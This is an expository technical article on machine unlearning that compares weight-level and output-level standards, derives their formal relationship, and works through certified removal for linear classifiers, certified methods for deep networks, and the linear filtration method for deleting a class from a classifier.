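# Weight-level and output-level standards for machine unlearning

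## What the two standards compare

Machine unlearning is the removal of selected training data from a machine learning model after training. Deleting the data from a database is not enough, because training has already used it to set the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to any input. Unlearning succeeds if the edited model matches one trained from scratch without the data, but researchers differ over what has to match. A weight-level standard requires the two models' weights to have the same, or nearly the same, probability distribution, while an output-level standard requires this only of their answers to queries.

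Which standard is enough depends on what access people have to the model. Some companies keep the weights and answer queries through a closed API. Others make an open-weight release, which lets anyone download the model, inspect it and fine-tune it (train it further).

### One withdrawal, many possible models

In *Making AI Forget You*, Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) reproduced an email that one of them had received from UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records from half a million people. Some participants had withdrawn, so researchers could no longer use their data. Suppose a hospital group has trained a model on such records to diagnose a disease, and one volunteer withdraws. The volunteer's records are the forget set, and everyone else's are the retain set. The group can always comply by discarding the model and running its training program again on only the retain set,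 which produces the retrained model. The only objection to retraining is the time it takes, which can be weeks for a large model.

The training program, however, can produce different weights from the same data. It usually starts from random weights and improves them in small steps, each computed on a randomly chosen batch of records. Changing the random seed changes the starting weights and the order of the batches, and therefore the final weights. Even a fixed seed does not remove all variation. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that floating-point arithmetic differs slightly between machines, so anyone who re-runs a logged training step has to tolerate a small mismatch in the weights.

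Training is therefore better viewed as a process that turns a dataset into a probability distribution over weights, with each run taking one draw. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) write Θ_S for the random model that results from training on a dataset S. With D for the full training data, F for the forget set and R for the retain set, the original model is a draw of Θ_D and the retrained model is a draw of Θ_R.

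The definitions compare distributions rather than single models because retraining has no single correct result. If the hospital group retrained twice on the retain set, it would get two different models. Even full retraining would therefore fail a rule that required the unlearned weights to equal those of one particular retrained model.

An unlearning standard has to consider how likely the weights are under retraining without the deleted data, which requires looking at a distribution over weights. Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer (2020), in *Machine Unlearning*, show that a looser rule, accepting any model that "could have been obtained" without the deleted data, excludes nothing. A computer stores weights in a finite number of bits, so a lucky guess could produce any model, including the original.

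### The two standards stated formally

Write Θ′ for the model that the unlearning procedure returns when it receives a draw of Θ_D and the forget set F. The exact weight-level standard is then short:

Θ′ and Θ_R have the same probability distribution.

Ginart and colleagues give this definition for the deletion of a single record, and require it to hold for every dataset and every record in it. Retraining meets it trivially. Cheaper methods rarely do for large models, so most work relaxes equality to closeness, and the usual measure of closeness comes from differential privacy, the mathematical theory of how much one person's record can change a published result. Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, call two random objects X and Y (ε,δ)-indistinguishable if, for every event S,

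Pr[X ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Y ∈ S] + δ, and
Pr[Y ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[X ∈ S] + δ.

An event here is anything one could check about the object, such as "the seventeenth weight exceeds 0.3" or "the model diagnoses this patient as healthy". If a retrained model has a 2% chance of satisfying some condition and ε is 0.5, the unlearned model's chance can be at most about 3.3%, plus a margin of error δ. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) recommends a δ much smaller than one divided by the number of records. The inequality has to hold in both directions, since an event that is common after unlearning and rare after retraining would distinguish the two procedures just as well as the reverse.

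If a fair coin toss decides whether an observer receives an unlearned model or a retrained one, the two inequalities imply that the observer can correctly guess which it is with probability at most (e^ε + δ)/(e^ε + 1), regardless of computing power. When δ is negligible, this bound is 52.5% at ε = 0.1, 73% at ε = 1, and above 99% at ε = 5, where the definition guarantees almost nothing. Readers therefore learn little from a reported (ε,δ) guarantee unless the paper gives the value of ε.

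The approximate weight-level standard requires Θ′ and Θ_R to be (ε,δ)-indistinguishable. The output-level standard compares transcripts, which record a model's answers to an observer's queries. Whatever queries the observer chooses, the transcripts from Θ′ and Θ_R must have the same distribution or be (ε,δ)-indistinguishable.

Published versions are often narrower than this. Baumhauer and colleagues, who introduced the output-level idea under the name "weak unlearning", compare the distribution of a classifier's logits (the raw scores it computes before turning them into probabilities) on one randomly drawn input. *FAST* (2023), a paper on image generators and similar models, compares the output separately for each possible input. Neither definition covers several answers taken together, which can matter. Suppose retraining produces, with equal chance, a model that answers yes to two particular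 questions or a model that answers no to both. Unlearning produces, also with equal chance, a model that answers yes and then no, or one that answers no and then yes. Each single answer is yes half the time in both cases, so testing one question at a time finds no difference. Asking the same model both questions reveals the difference, because the two answers always match after retraining and never match after unlearning.

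Papers on machine unlearning use "strong" and "weak" in different ways. In the survey *Machine Unlearning*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) use "strong" for approximate closeness of weights and "weak" for closeness of final outputs. Neel and colleagues use the terms to distinguish running times. Their strong algorithms do not slow down much as deletion requests accumulate. Both their strong and weak unlearning concern the distribution of weights.

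### The post-processing rule

The two standards are linked because applying the same computation to two objects cannot make them easier to tell apart. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* proves this for δ = 0, and *Formalization of Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2024) states it for any ε and δ and any randomised computation. Both consider algorithms run on datasets that differ in one record, but the argument uses only the inequalities above, so it also applies to unlearned and retrained weights.

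The proof takes a few lines. Let g be any computation on weights, and S any event about its result. Let T be the set of all weights that g sends into S. Then

Pr[g(X) ∈ S] = Pr[X ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Y ∈ T] + δ = e^ε · Pr[g(Y) ∈ S] + δ.

If g uses random numbers of its own, fix them, apply the same steps, and average over them at the end.

A model's answers are computed from its weights, however many queries it receives and even if each query depends on earlier answers. A weight-level guarantee therefore implies the output-level standard with the same ε and δ for every possible query, including those nobody thought to test.

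Fine-tuning is also a computation on weights, so if the unlearned and retrained weights are (ε,δ)-indistinguishable, they remain so after anyone fine-tunes both in the same way, on any data. This guarantee matters most for models that people can download. It holds even for fine-tuning on the forget set, which will bring the deleted knowledge back just as fast in the retrained model as in the unlearned one.

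The computation g may use any outside information except information about the particular draw that produced the weights, such as a copy of the original model. If the unlearning procedure has no randomness, someone who kept the original model can apply the same edit and recognise the result. Neel and colleagues note that standard deletion guarantees do not cover an observer who sees the model both before and after a deletion, and they cite attacks that use both versions to work out whose data the operator removed. They avoid the problem by adding fresh noise at every deletion.

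An output-level guarantee does not imply a weight-level one. If a model's answers are close to those of a retrained model, then anything computed from those answers, such as a smaller model trained to imitate them, is also close, but the weights can differ by any amount. Baumhauer and colleagues prove this with a deliberately dishonest construction. An operator who receives a deletion request trains a new model without the data, stores it with the old one in a single package, and has the package answer every query with the new model. The answers match those of a retrained model perfectly, but anyone who obtains the package also obtains the old model, with the deleted data's full influence. The researchers conclude that their output-level definition is suitable only for parties who act in good faith.

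The two standards can give different results even when developers act in good faith. *FAST* treats filtering a generator's outputs as a form of weak unlearning, for cases where nobody can change the generator itself. This filtering leaves the generator's weights unchanged.

### Small distances and close distributions

Many papers measure the success of unlearning by the Euclidean distance between the unlearned weights and the retrained weights. This does not test the weight-level standard, though it looks similar, because that standard compares distributions of weights. The distance can be small when the distributions are not close, and large when they are.

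A training program with no randomness always returns the same weights w when it runs on the retain set. If an unlearning procedure always returns weights a millionth away from w, the event "the weights equal w exactly" has probability 1 under retraining and 0 under unlearning, and no value of ε can bound the ratio of these probabilities. Anyone who can retrain can therefore tell unlearning from retraining every time. Conversely, two retraining runs with different seeds can produce weights that are far apart, even though both come from the same distribution.

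Noise is what connects the two ideas. Neel and colleagues study models whose training error is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point. Removing one record from a large dataset shifts that point only slightly, so a few further training steps on the remaining records bring the old weights close to the place where retraining would end. Call the largest possible gap between the two endpoints Δ. Before publication, the operator adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every weight. Two such noisy clouds whose centres lie at most Δ apart are (ε,δ)-indistinguishable with

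ε = Δ²/(2σ²) + (Δ/σ) · √(2 ln(1/δ)).

If the noise is ten times as large as the gap and δ is one in 100,000, ε is about 0.48. If σ is zero, the formula gives no finite ε, however small the gap. Noise reduces accuracy because it pushes the weights away from the best point. The reference also changes, because the retrained model gets the same noise before publication. Certified removal, a method for linear classifiers, uses the same idea. Deep neural networks generally do not have a single lowest point, so Δ is much harder to bound for them.

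Thudi and colleagues give another argument against using distance between weights. Training on a batch of records moves the weights by the average of the steps each record would produce alone, and quite different batches can have almost the same average. In experiments on standard models and datasets, they replaced batches that contained the records due for deletion with batches that did not, and reached the same weights up to a small error at each step. An operator could therefore leave a model unchanged and present a training history in which those records never appear. Thudi and colleagues conclude that weights alone cannot prove unlearning, and that only the algorithm that produced the weights can justify the claim.

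They conclude that this invalidates all the approximate methods that existed when they wrote. That seems too strong for methods with a proven distributional guarantee, because such a guarantee already applies to the algorithm, covering all the weights it might return and how often it returns them. But the argument does show that an outsider cannot confirm from a single file of weights that its producer met the weight-level standard. The outsider also needs to know the procedure and have some assurance that the operator ran it.

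Some papers switch between the two standards without saying so. *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* (2025) calls "parameter indistinguishability", a weight-level standard, the central concept of ideal unlearning. It then explains the term with an output-level standard, requiring the unlearned model to closely mimic the retrained one in output space.

In differential privacy, the output of a training algorithm is the trained model's weights, so "output perturbation" means adding noise to the weights. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2009) uses the term for computing the best weight vector and then adding a random vector to it, in contrast with "objective perturbation", which adds noise to the function that training minimises. *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) uses it in the same way,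 for a procedure that retrains briefly on the retain set and then adds Gaussian noise to the weights. A reader could easily mistake output perturbation for adding noise to a model's answers, and so classify it under the output-level standard.

### Who is looking

The output-level standard assumes an observer who can only send queries and read answers, while the weight-level standard assumes one who has the weights and can run them, inspect them, compare them with other weights and fine-tune them. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) treats both observers as adversaries in a game like those cryptographers use to define security. The adversary chooses which data the operator must delete, then tries to distinguish the unlearned model from a control model that never had the data. It receives the models themselves in the white-box version and can only query them in the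 black-box version. Unlearning succeeds if no adversary with realistic computing power does noticeably better than chance. This definition is weaker than (ε,δ)-indistinguishability in one respect, because (ε,δ)-indistinguishability does not limit the adversary's computing power. It is stricter about the adversary's success, allowing only a negligible advantage over chance, whereas (ε,δ)-indistinguishability with ε = 1 allows an observer to guess correctly up to 73% of the time.

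An open-weight release lets anyone inspect the model's weights. A closed API is meant to limit the public to queries, but the operator's staff still have access to the weights, as would a regulator with inspection powers or anyone who stole them.

Observers who send queries also see different amounts, because some services return scores or probabilities and others return only a label or a piece of text. Since the service computes the label from the scores, the post-processing rule applies again. A guarantee for the scores also covers the label, but not the reverse. If an operator checks only the text of a model's answers and later starts returning probabilities with them, the check does not cover the probabilities, even though the weights have not changed.

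## Weight-level removal with a guarantee: a linear classifier

An operator that wants to publish weights without retraining after each withdrawal needs a removal procedure with a proven guarantee. Guo and colleagues introduced one for linear classifiers, called certified removal, in 2020. The operator adds random noise once, during training, and then makes a quick correction to the weights after each withdrawal. It retrains only when the accumulated error from these corrections becomes too large for the noise to hide. *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) gives both the training and removal algorithms in full.

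### Training with a random tilt

Suppose the hospital group describes each patient by a list of measurements x, scaled so that the list has length at most 1, and a diagnosis y of +1 or −1. A linear classifier multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, θ·x. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise

L(θ; D) = Σ [ ℓ(θ·x, y) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² ],

where the sum runs over all records in D. The loss ℓ is small when the score points towards the right diagnosis. In logistic regression it is ln(1 + e^(−y θ·x)). The second part penalises large weights, with a strength λ that the operator chooses. Together they give L the shape of a bowl with a single lowest point.

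Certified removal adds one more term, b·θ, where b is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. This tilts the bowl in a random direction and moves its lowest point. The gradient (the slope in every direction) is zero at the lowest point of the tilted bowl, so the trained weights satisfy

∇L(θ; D) = −b.

The random b gives training a distribution over weights even if the rest of the program has no randomness.

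### Removing a record

When a volunteer with record z withdraws, z drops out of the sum, and the old weights no longer sit at the lowest point. The Newton step approximates the new loss by a parabola with the same slope and curvature at the old weights, then jumps to the bottom of that parabola:

θ⁻ = θ + H⁻¹ ∇L(θ; z).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the remaining records. It measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction. In directions where the loss curves sharply, one record could not have moved the weights far, so the correction is small.

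If the loss were exactly quadratic, as in linear regression with squared errors, the step would land on the new lowest point and the removal would be exact. The curvature of the logistic loss varies from place to place, so the step lands close to the lowest point and leaves a small gradient u. The new weights then satisfy ∇L(θ⁻; R) = −(b − u), which makes them exactly the weights that retraining would have produced if it had drawn the noise b − u instead of b. An observer who wants to detect the removal has to tell these two noise vectors apart, and that is hard if u is short compared with σ. Guo and colleagues proved that the weights meet the (ε,δ) weight-level standard as long as the length of u stays below

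σε / √(2 ln(3/(2δ))).

The operator does not calculate u. It keeps a running upper bound on its length, which starts at zero and grows at each removal by

γ · ‖X‖ · ‖Δθ‖ · ‖XΔθ‖.

Here Δθ is the correction just made, X is the table of remaining records, and γ limits how fast the curvature of ℓ can change (about 0.1 for the logistic loss). Since Δθ appears twice, a correction half as long adds a quarter as much to the running total. When the total passes the limit, the operator retrains with a fresh b and resets the total to zero.

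With σ = 10 and δ = 0.0001, the limit is about 2.28 at ε = 1. If a typical removal added 0.002 to the total, the operator could remove 1,140 records before retraining. At ε = 0.1 it could remove only 114. A larger σ raises the limit but moves the weights further from their best values. A larger λ shortens the corrections but makes the model fit the data less closely.

Marchant and colleagues report that in Guo and colleagues' experiments, an update was about a thousand times faster than retraining, and the method supported up to 10,000 updates before retraining with only a small drop in accuracy. One example task is to train a linear classifier to distinguish handwritten 3s from 8s in MNIST, with σ = 10 and λ = 0.001, and then remove 1,000 training images.

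Linear classifiers do badly on raw pixels in harder image tasks, so developers usually train them on features extracted by a deep network. The certificate for the linear layer is enough if that network was trained only on public data that nobody can withdraw, but a network trained on the patients' own images needs a guarantee too. Training the network with differential privacy provides one, but that guarantee weakens as more patients withdraw their data. An (ε,δ) guarantee for one record becomes (kε, ke^(kε)δ) for k records, so the feature network may need retraining long before the linear layer does.

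### What ε lets an observer infer

The guessing limits for the coin-toss test in the previous section follow from the definition in a few lines. Take δ = 0. Any strategy comes down to choosing a set S of weights for which the observer guesses "unlearned". If unlearned weights fall in S with probability p and retrained weights with probability q, the guess is right with probability ½p + ½(1 − q). The definition requires p ≤ e^ε·q and 1 − q ≤ e^ε·(1 − p). The best case for the observer is equality in both, which gives p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and q = 1/(1 + e^ε). The guess is then right with probability

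e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

Observers rarely start from even odds. A journalist might think there is a 10% chance that the hospital group removed anyone. By Bayes' rule, seeing the weights can multiply those odds by at most e^ε.

| ε | Best guess from even odds | Highest possible belief, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.2% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94.3% |

These are upper limits for the best possible observer, and a practical attack may do much worse. But the limit is higher when the observer is trying to tell which person withdrew. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) shows that two unlearned models with the same retain set but different removed records are each within ε of the same retrained model, and are therefore guaranteed only to be within 2ε of each other. At ε = 1, an observer who knows all the retained records, and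 knows that one of two candidates was in the training data and then withdrew, could name the right one up to 88% of the time.

### What the certificate assumes

The proof requires a convex loss, a positive λ, records of bounded length and a known value of γ. It also assumes that training reached the minimum, because the running total starts at zero. An operator who stops training early has to include the remaining gradient in that total.

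The observer must also not know b. Anyone with b and the retained records could tell a removal from retraining by adding b to the gradient at the published weights, since the sum is zero after retraining and equals u after a removal. Neither the Newton step nor the running total uses b, so the operator can delete it as soon as training ends. Marchant and colleagues' strongest attacker sees other users' training data and the state of the model, but not b.

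Their attacker wants to make removal slow. It controls a few user accounts and submits training records with slightly altered features and unchanged labels, choosing the alterations so that removing the records will need large corrections. When it later requests deletion, the running total exceeds the limit and the operator has to retrain. The guarantee still holds, but the method loses its speed, which was its only advantage over retraining. An operator that accepts data from the public therefore cannot use tests on ordinary records to predict how much computation removal will take.

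### Deep networks

In a deep network, whose loss is not bowl-shaped, the Hessian can have directions of zero or negative curvature, in which the Newton step is undefined or points the wrong way, and retraining may end far from the original weights. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, kept the Newton step and changed the problem around it. They add a constant λ to the curvature in every direction, large enough to make all of it positive, and limit the weight vector to a length C during training. The distance Δ between the corrected weights and the retrained ones then satisfies

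Δ ≤ 2C(MC + λ) / (λ + λ_min),

where M limits how fast the Hessian can change and λ_min is the smallest curvature at the trained weights. The operator adds noise with a standard deviation of at least (Δ/ε)·√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) to every weight.

This guarantee is valid but requires a lot of noise. The theorem requires λ to exceed the largest curvature, so the denominator is less than 2λ and the bound is always greater than C. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise in each weight would need a standard deviation of more than 4.8 times C, the maximum length of the entire weight vector. Reducing the standard deviation to a hundredth of the bound would raise the certified ε above 5,000. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that values of ε below 1 are sometimes hard to reach for deep networks.

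*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) dropped the assumptions about the loss. Its operator first shrinks the weight vector to a fixed length if it is longer. It then fine-tunes on the retain set, capping the length of each gradient, pulling the weights towards zero and adding Gaussian noise at every step. The reference is a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy steps. Because no step uses the forget set, none can move the unlearned and reference distributions further apart, and the noise brings them strictly closer. Once the target (ε,δ) is reached, the operator can fine-tune without noise, and the post-processing rule preserves the guarantee.

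Spreading the noise over many steps greatly reduces the amount needed. One run on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, limited the weights to length 20. Adding all the noise at once would have required a standard deviation of about 194 in every weight for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The run used 0.25 per step for 30 steps. Accuracy still fell almost to zero, but ordinary fine-tuning then overtook retraining within about one epoch (one pass through the data). Across the CIFAR-10 experiments, which used a network of only about 20,000 weights and a random tenth of the data as the forget set, the method reached 50% accuracy after 23 epochs, against 30 for retraining.

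Koloskova and colleagues attribute the quick recovery to useful information that survives from the original model, but the settings of that run make this doubtful. Each step halves the weights before adding noise, so 30 steps shrink the direct contribution of the original weights about a billionfold. The capped gradients move the weights by at most 0.1 per step, while the added noise has a length of about 35. The resulting weights are close to random, and much of the gain over retraining may come from starting at a better scale.

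A certificate of this kind cannot ensure both good accuracy and a large saving over the fastest possible retraining. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, point out that the guarantee holds from any starting weights, including random ones. If a certain number of noisy steps turns the trained model into a good model, the same number must work nearly as well from random weights, which would itself be a way of retraining.

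Noise also does more damage in larger models, because the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. When Dolgova and Stich applied noisy fine-tuning to ViT-Tiny, a small image model, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 88% to below 20% and did not recover after 300 further steps. To limit the damage, they divide the weights into blocks and add noise to one block at a time while the others stay fixed. The noise per weight is unchanged, but each step disturbs a smaller part of the network. They also replace the limit on the length of the weights with an estimate of how far apart the original and retrained models are. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 this substantially reduces the loss of accuracy. However, if the estimated distance is too small, the certificate's stated ε is wrong.

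Koloskova and colleagues also placed a small trainable network on top of fixed features from public images, the same arrangement that works for linear classifiers. With ε = 1, the removal method reached 60% accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, in 32 epochs, while retraining took 34 epochs to reach the same accuracy. A model trained from the start with differential privacy never exceeded 20%, even at ε = 50.

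Some of the noise in these methods may be unnecessary. Differential privacy has to hide one record in any possible dataset, however unusual. Unlearning compares two ways of reaching a model for the same retain set, so the retain set can determine the amount of noise. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal, 2026) calls the relevant quantity retain sensitivity, the largest change that any removed records could have made to a result computed from this retain set. For a median age, the worst case over all datasets depends on the full range of possible ages, but in a large hospital the median moves only between patients of neighbouring ages.

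For the Newton step, the noise falls by at least the cube of the ratio between the curvature that the retained records actually give the loss and the worst-case curvature, so ten times more curvature cuts the noise at least a thousandfold. In tests with logistic regression on MNIST images reduced to between 15 and 50 numbers, worst-case noise left predictions close to random when λ was small, while the smaller noise gave accuracy near that of retraining. But Heinzler and colleagues prove this only for convex models and leave modern large networks to future work. Their method also requires the operator to keep the whole retain set, and the noise level depends on the people who stayed, so the certificate does not necessarily protect them. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, describes most unlearning theory as limited to low-dimensional, convex settings and its fundamental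 limits as largely unknown.

### Published weights and kept state

A certificate for published weights does not automatically cover what the operator keeps, such as the retained records, training checkpoints and earlier versions of the model. Neel and colleagues formalise the difference with a publishing function, which adds noise to the operator's internal weights and releases the result. The operator keeps the noiseless weights as a secret state and starts the next update from them. These internal weights fail the weight-level standard, so the guarantee holds in full for the file a customer downloads but does not cover the internal file, which an employee or a thief could copy.

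Neel and colleagues call an algorithm "perfect" if it can work without such a secret, saving only the noisy weights. Each update then needs extra steps, because the previous noise has moved the weights away from the loss's lowest point. For losses whose curvature never falls below a fixed positive value, the trade-off between accuracy and running time stays the same up to constant factors. Their technique did not give useful perfect algorithms for convex losses that may be flat in places.

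Certified removal needs no secret weights, since its noise enters during training. Its weak point is the earlier version of the model. The Newton step has no randomness, so the change from one version to the next satisfies

H·Δθ = ∇L(θ; z) = ℓ′·x + λθ,

where ℓ′ is the slope of the loss at the withdrawn patient's score. Someone with both versions and a good estimate of H can compute the left side, subtract λθ, and obtain the patient's measurements x up to a scale factor. An operator of a closed API can delete the old file, but after an open-weight release, copies of it remain in other people's hands. Neel and colleagues' fresh noise at each publication limits this leak: the two versions together satisfy (2ε,2δ)-differential privacy.

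A later paper, *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2025), considers an attacker who obtains everything the system stores after a removal. Its standard requires this stored state to be (ε,δ)-indistinguishable from the state after training on S′ without the deleted records, where S′ is a subset of the data. The operator must fix S′ before it knows who will withdraw.

This changes what an operator must do with a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups with the widest possible gap. Only the records at the edge of the gap, the support vectors, determine the classifier's boundary, so an operator could store those and discard the rest. If a patient whose record is not a support vector withdraws, the operator doesn't need to do anything. If the record is a support vector, the operator retrains on the other support vectors. This procedure would fail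 the ordinary weight-level standard, because retraining on the full retain set might turn a discarded record into a new support vector and move the boundary.

System-aware unlearning is therefore stricter than the ordinary standard about what the operator stores, but looser about the comparison model. Lu and colleagues prove that what remains of S′ reveals no more about the deleted people than the whole retain set does. This supports the looser comparison on privacy grounds, but the resulting model may differ noticeably from one retrained on the whole retain set. Each deletion from S′ also leaves the model with less training data, even if thousands of usable records were once available.

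The ordinary standard, which judges unlearning against full retraining, pushes operators to keep more data. Lu and colleagues cite a proof that exact unlearning for linear classifiers under this standard requires storing the entire dataset. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) shows that an operator can discard the records and remove people using just the model and the forget set only if the model itself carries enough information to determine the retrained result for every deletion request it must support. A hospital group that deleted its records and honoured withdrawals this way would have to leave much of the information about its patients in the weights.

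## Output-level removal: filtering a class out of a classifier's logits

Certificates for deep networks require so much noise or extra training that an operator may prefer a weaker guarantee. Weak unlearning, from Baumhauer and colleagues, is one such guarantee, and their 2020 paper also gives a method that comes close to meeting it and takes little compute. They assume that one person owns all the training data for a class, as in a face recognition system that opens an office door, where each employee is a class. When an employee leaves and asks for deletion, the operator must remove that employee's class.

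### Two definitions

The stricter of Baumhauer and colleagues' two definitions applies the exact weight-level standard to classes, using a reference classifier that has no output for the deleted class. They thought this might be unachievable for neural networks, because researchers do not understand well how a network represents what it has learned.

Weak unlearning requires only that the logits of the unlearned classifier and a retrained one have the same distribution on a randomly drawn input. The stricter definition with ε and δ both zero implies weak unlearning by the post-processing rule.

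Read literally, the weak definition permits more than its motivation suggests, because it compares logits without the inputs that produced them. Suppose half of all pictures show cats and half show dogs, and a retrained classifier gives (5,1) to every cat and (1,5) to every dog. A classifier that swaps these logits gets every picture wrong, but it passes because its logits have the same distribution. Comparing pairs of inputs and logits would fix this problem. Baumhauer and colleagues' experiments partly avoid it by testing the pictures of each class separately.

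### How linear filtration works

Their method, linear filtration, applies to any classifier whose last layer computes the logits as W·f(x), where f(x) is the list of features that the earlier layers extract from the input and W is a matrix with one row of weights per class.

The operator first runs some pictures of each class through the classifier and averages the logits. With three classes, the averages might be

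a₀ = (8, 1, −1), a₁ = (0, 6, 1), a₂ = (0, 2, 5).

To delete class 0, the operator drops the first number from each of the averages a₀, a₁ and a₂, which leaves (1,−1), (6,1) and (2,5). The operator then replaces (1,−1) with a chosen vector z. The filtration matrix F sends a₀ to z, a₁ to (6,1) and a₂ to (2,5). If the three averages are linearly independent, F is unique and equals B·A⁻¹, where the columns of A are the averages and the columns of B are z, (6,1) and (2,5).

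The simplest choice, z = (1,−1), drops the output for class 0. Baumhauer and colleagues call this the naive method and use it as a baseline. They expected the remaining logits for a class-0 picture to be unnaturally low, since the original classifier learned to put such pictures only in class 0. Their preferred method, normalisation, therefore raises both numbers by the same amount until their mean equals the mean of the other replacement entries. In the example, (1,−1) has mean 0 and the other entries, 6, 1, 2 and 5, have mean 3.5, so z becomes (4.5, 2.5). The difference between the two numbers stays at 2 because it may hold useful information about how a classifier would naturally misclassify class-0 pictures.

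The filter does not have to remain a separate step. Because F·(W·f(x)) = (F·W)·f(x), the operator can store the product F·W as the new last layer and delete W. This matters if the operator may no longer keep the original classifier. For the normalised example,

F = [ 0.4375 1 0 ; 0.4375 0 1 ],

so the two rows of the new last layer are W₁ + 0.4375·W₀ and W₂ + 0.4375·W₀. The naive method drops the deleted class's row W₀ entirely, while normalisation mixes a share of it into every row that remains. Both leave the feature extractor f as it was.

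Almost all the computation goes into predicting the logits used to compute the averages, and a few images per class are enough. Deleting several classes at once takes practically the same amount of computation as deleting one.

### Telling the models apart

To test the method, Baumhauer and colleagues trained 100 small convolutional networks on all of CIFAR-10 and another 100 on CIFAR-10 without its aeroplanes. They filtered the aeroplane class out of the first hundred and ran the test images through all 200 networks. They then trained a separate classifier to guess, from a single logit vector, whether it came from a filtered network or a retrained one. For this classifier, 70 networks of each kind supplied the training data and the other 30 supplied the test data. The score, which they call classifier advantage, is

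2 × (accuracy − ½),

so 0 means guessing and 1 means never being wrong.

With nearest neighbours as the guessing method, the advantage on aeroplane pictures was 0.609 after naive removal (about 80% of guesses correct) and 0.146 after normalisation (about 57%). Random forests and AdaBoost also did much worse against normalisation. Replacing (1,−1) with zeros or random numbers did not help. The nearest-neighbour advantage stayed above 0.63, and about a fifth of all predicted labels changed.

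Each score measures how well one particular guesser does, so it cannot certify unlearning. By the formula in the previous section, an accuracy of 57% implies that ε for a single logit vector is at least about 0.3 if δ is zero, and a better guesser could only raise this bound. Another test, which compares the two groups' logits along 1,000 random directions, gave a distance of 0.115 for the naive method and 0.038 for normalisation, compared with 0.015 between two batches of retrained networks. In the version published in 2022, Baumhauer and colleagues describe linear filtration as a heuristic that does not strictly meet their weak definition.

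The gains were smaller on other data. On MNIST, the nearest-neighbour advantage fell from 0.593 to 0.327. On 400 face photographs, with 4 of 40 people removed, it fell only from 0.467 to 0.381, which still allows a correct guess 69% of the time. Of the possible uses, face recognition best fits the assumption of one person per class.

The 2022 version adds a comparison in which the operator keeps f and retrains only the last layer on the remaining classes. The guesser's advantage rose to 0.951 on aeroplanes and was almost as high, 0.949, on pictures of the remaining classes. These networks use the same features as the filtered ones, so they are unlikely to retain more information about aeroplanes. The score measures any difference from full retraining, including differences unrelated to the deleted data.

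### Why the gain is visible only in raw logits

Normalisation never changes a label or a probability relative to the naive method, which follows from a short calculation. As the averages are linearly independent, any logit vector ℓ is a combination of them:

ℓ = t₀·a₀ + t₁·a₁ + t₂·a₂.

The filter replaces a₀ with z and shortens a₁ and a₂, whichever method the operator uses. The two choices of z differ by the same number c in every entry (3.5 in the example), so

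normalised logits = naive logits + t₀·c·(1, 1).

Every logit of a given input shifts by the same amount, t₀·c. To get probabilities, the classifier raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. The shift multiplies each result and the sum by the same factor, which cancels, so the probabilities don't change.

Take an input with original logits (6, 2, 1). The first entries of a₁ and a₂ are zero, so t₀ = 6/8 = 0.75 and the shift is 2.625. The naive method returns (2, 1) and normalisation returns (4.625, 3.625). Both give probabilities of 73.1% and 26.9%. The same happens for the average picture of class 0, though not if the operator sets z to zero:

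| Method | Logits | Probabilities | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | (1, −1) | 88.1%, 11.9% | class 1 |
| Normalisation | (4.5, 2.5) | 88.1%, 11.9% | class 1 |
| Zeros | (0, 0) | 50%, 50% | tie |

Baumhauer and colleagues' results fit this. On CIFAR-10, normalisation changed 0.0% of the naive method's labels, and both methods had a mean accuracy of 69.2%. The researchers list this agreement among their experimental findings, but the algebra guarantees it for every input. They also show that the probabilities a normalised network assigns to aeroplanes are similar to those of retrained networks. The naive method would have produced exactly the same probabilities as the normalised network.

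The same reasoning applies to the test of model inversion, an attack that reconstructs a typical image of a class by adjusting the input until the model responds strongly. Reconstructions of a deleted face stayed recognisable after naive removal but became badly distorted after normalisation. An attack that used only probabilities would have worked equally well against both methods, so normalisation again protects only against attackers who use raw logits.

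The drop from 0.609 to 0.146 therefore matters only for services that return raw logits and keep the weights private. If a service returns labels, probabilities or log-probabilities, its operator gains nothing from normalisation and can cut off the class's output instead. Anyone who downloads the model can read its features, which the filter does not change.

An output-level standard must specify the interface it covers. *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning* (2022) does this with an output function O. It starts from definitions that compare the weights of two models, assumes that an adversary sees a model only through O, and applies O to both models before comparing them. The naive method and normalisation are different procedures with different scores if O returns logits, but they are the same procedure if O returns probabilities.

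### What probabilities still give away

Removing a class's output from a classifier rescales the original probabilities of the remaining classes so that they add up to 100%. *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram, 2025) found that retrained networks give more probability to similar classes than this rescaling predicts, so matching the rescaled probabilities is not the same as matching a retrained model's. For example, a network that has never seen automobiles tends to classify them as trucks.

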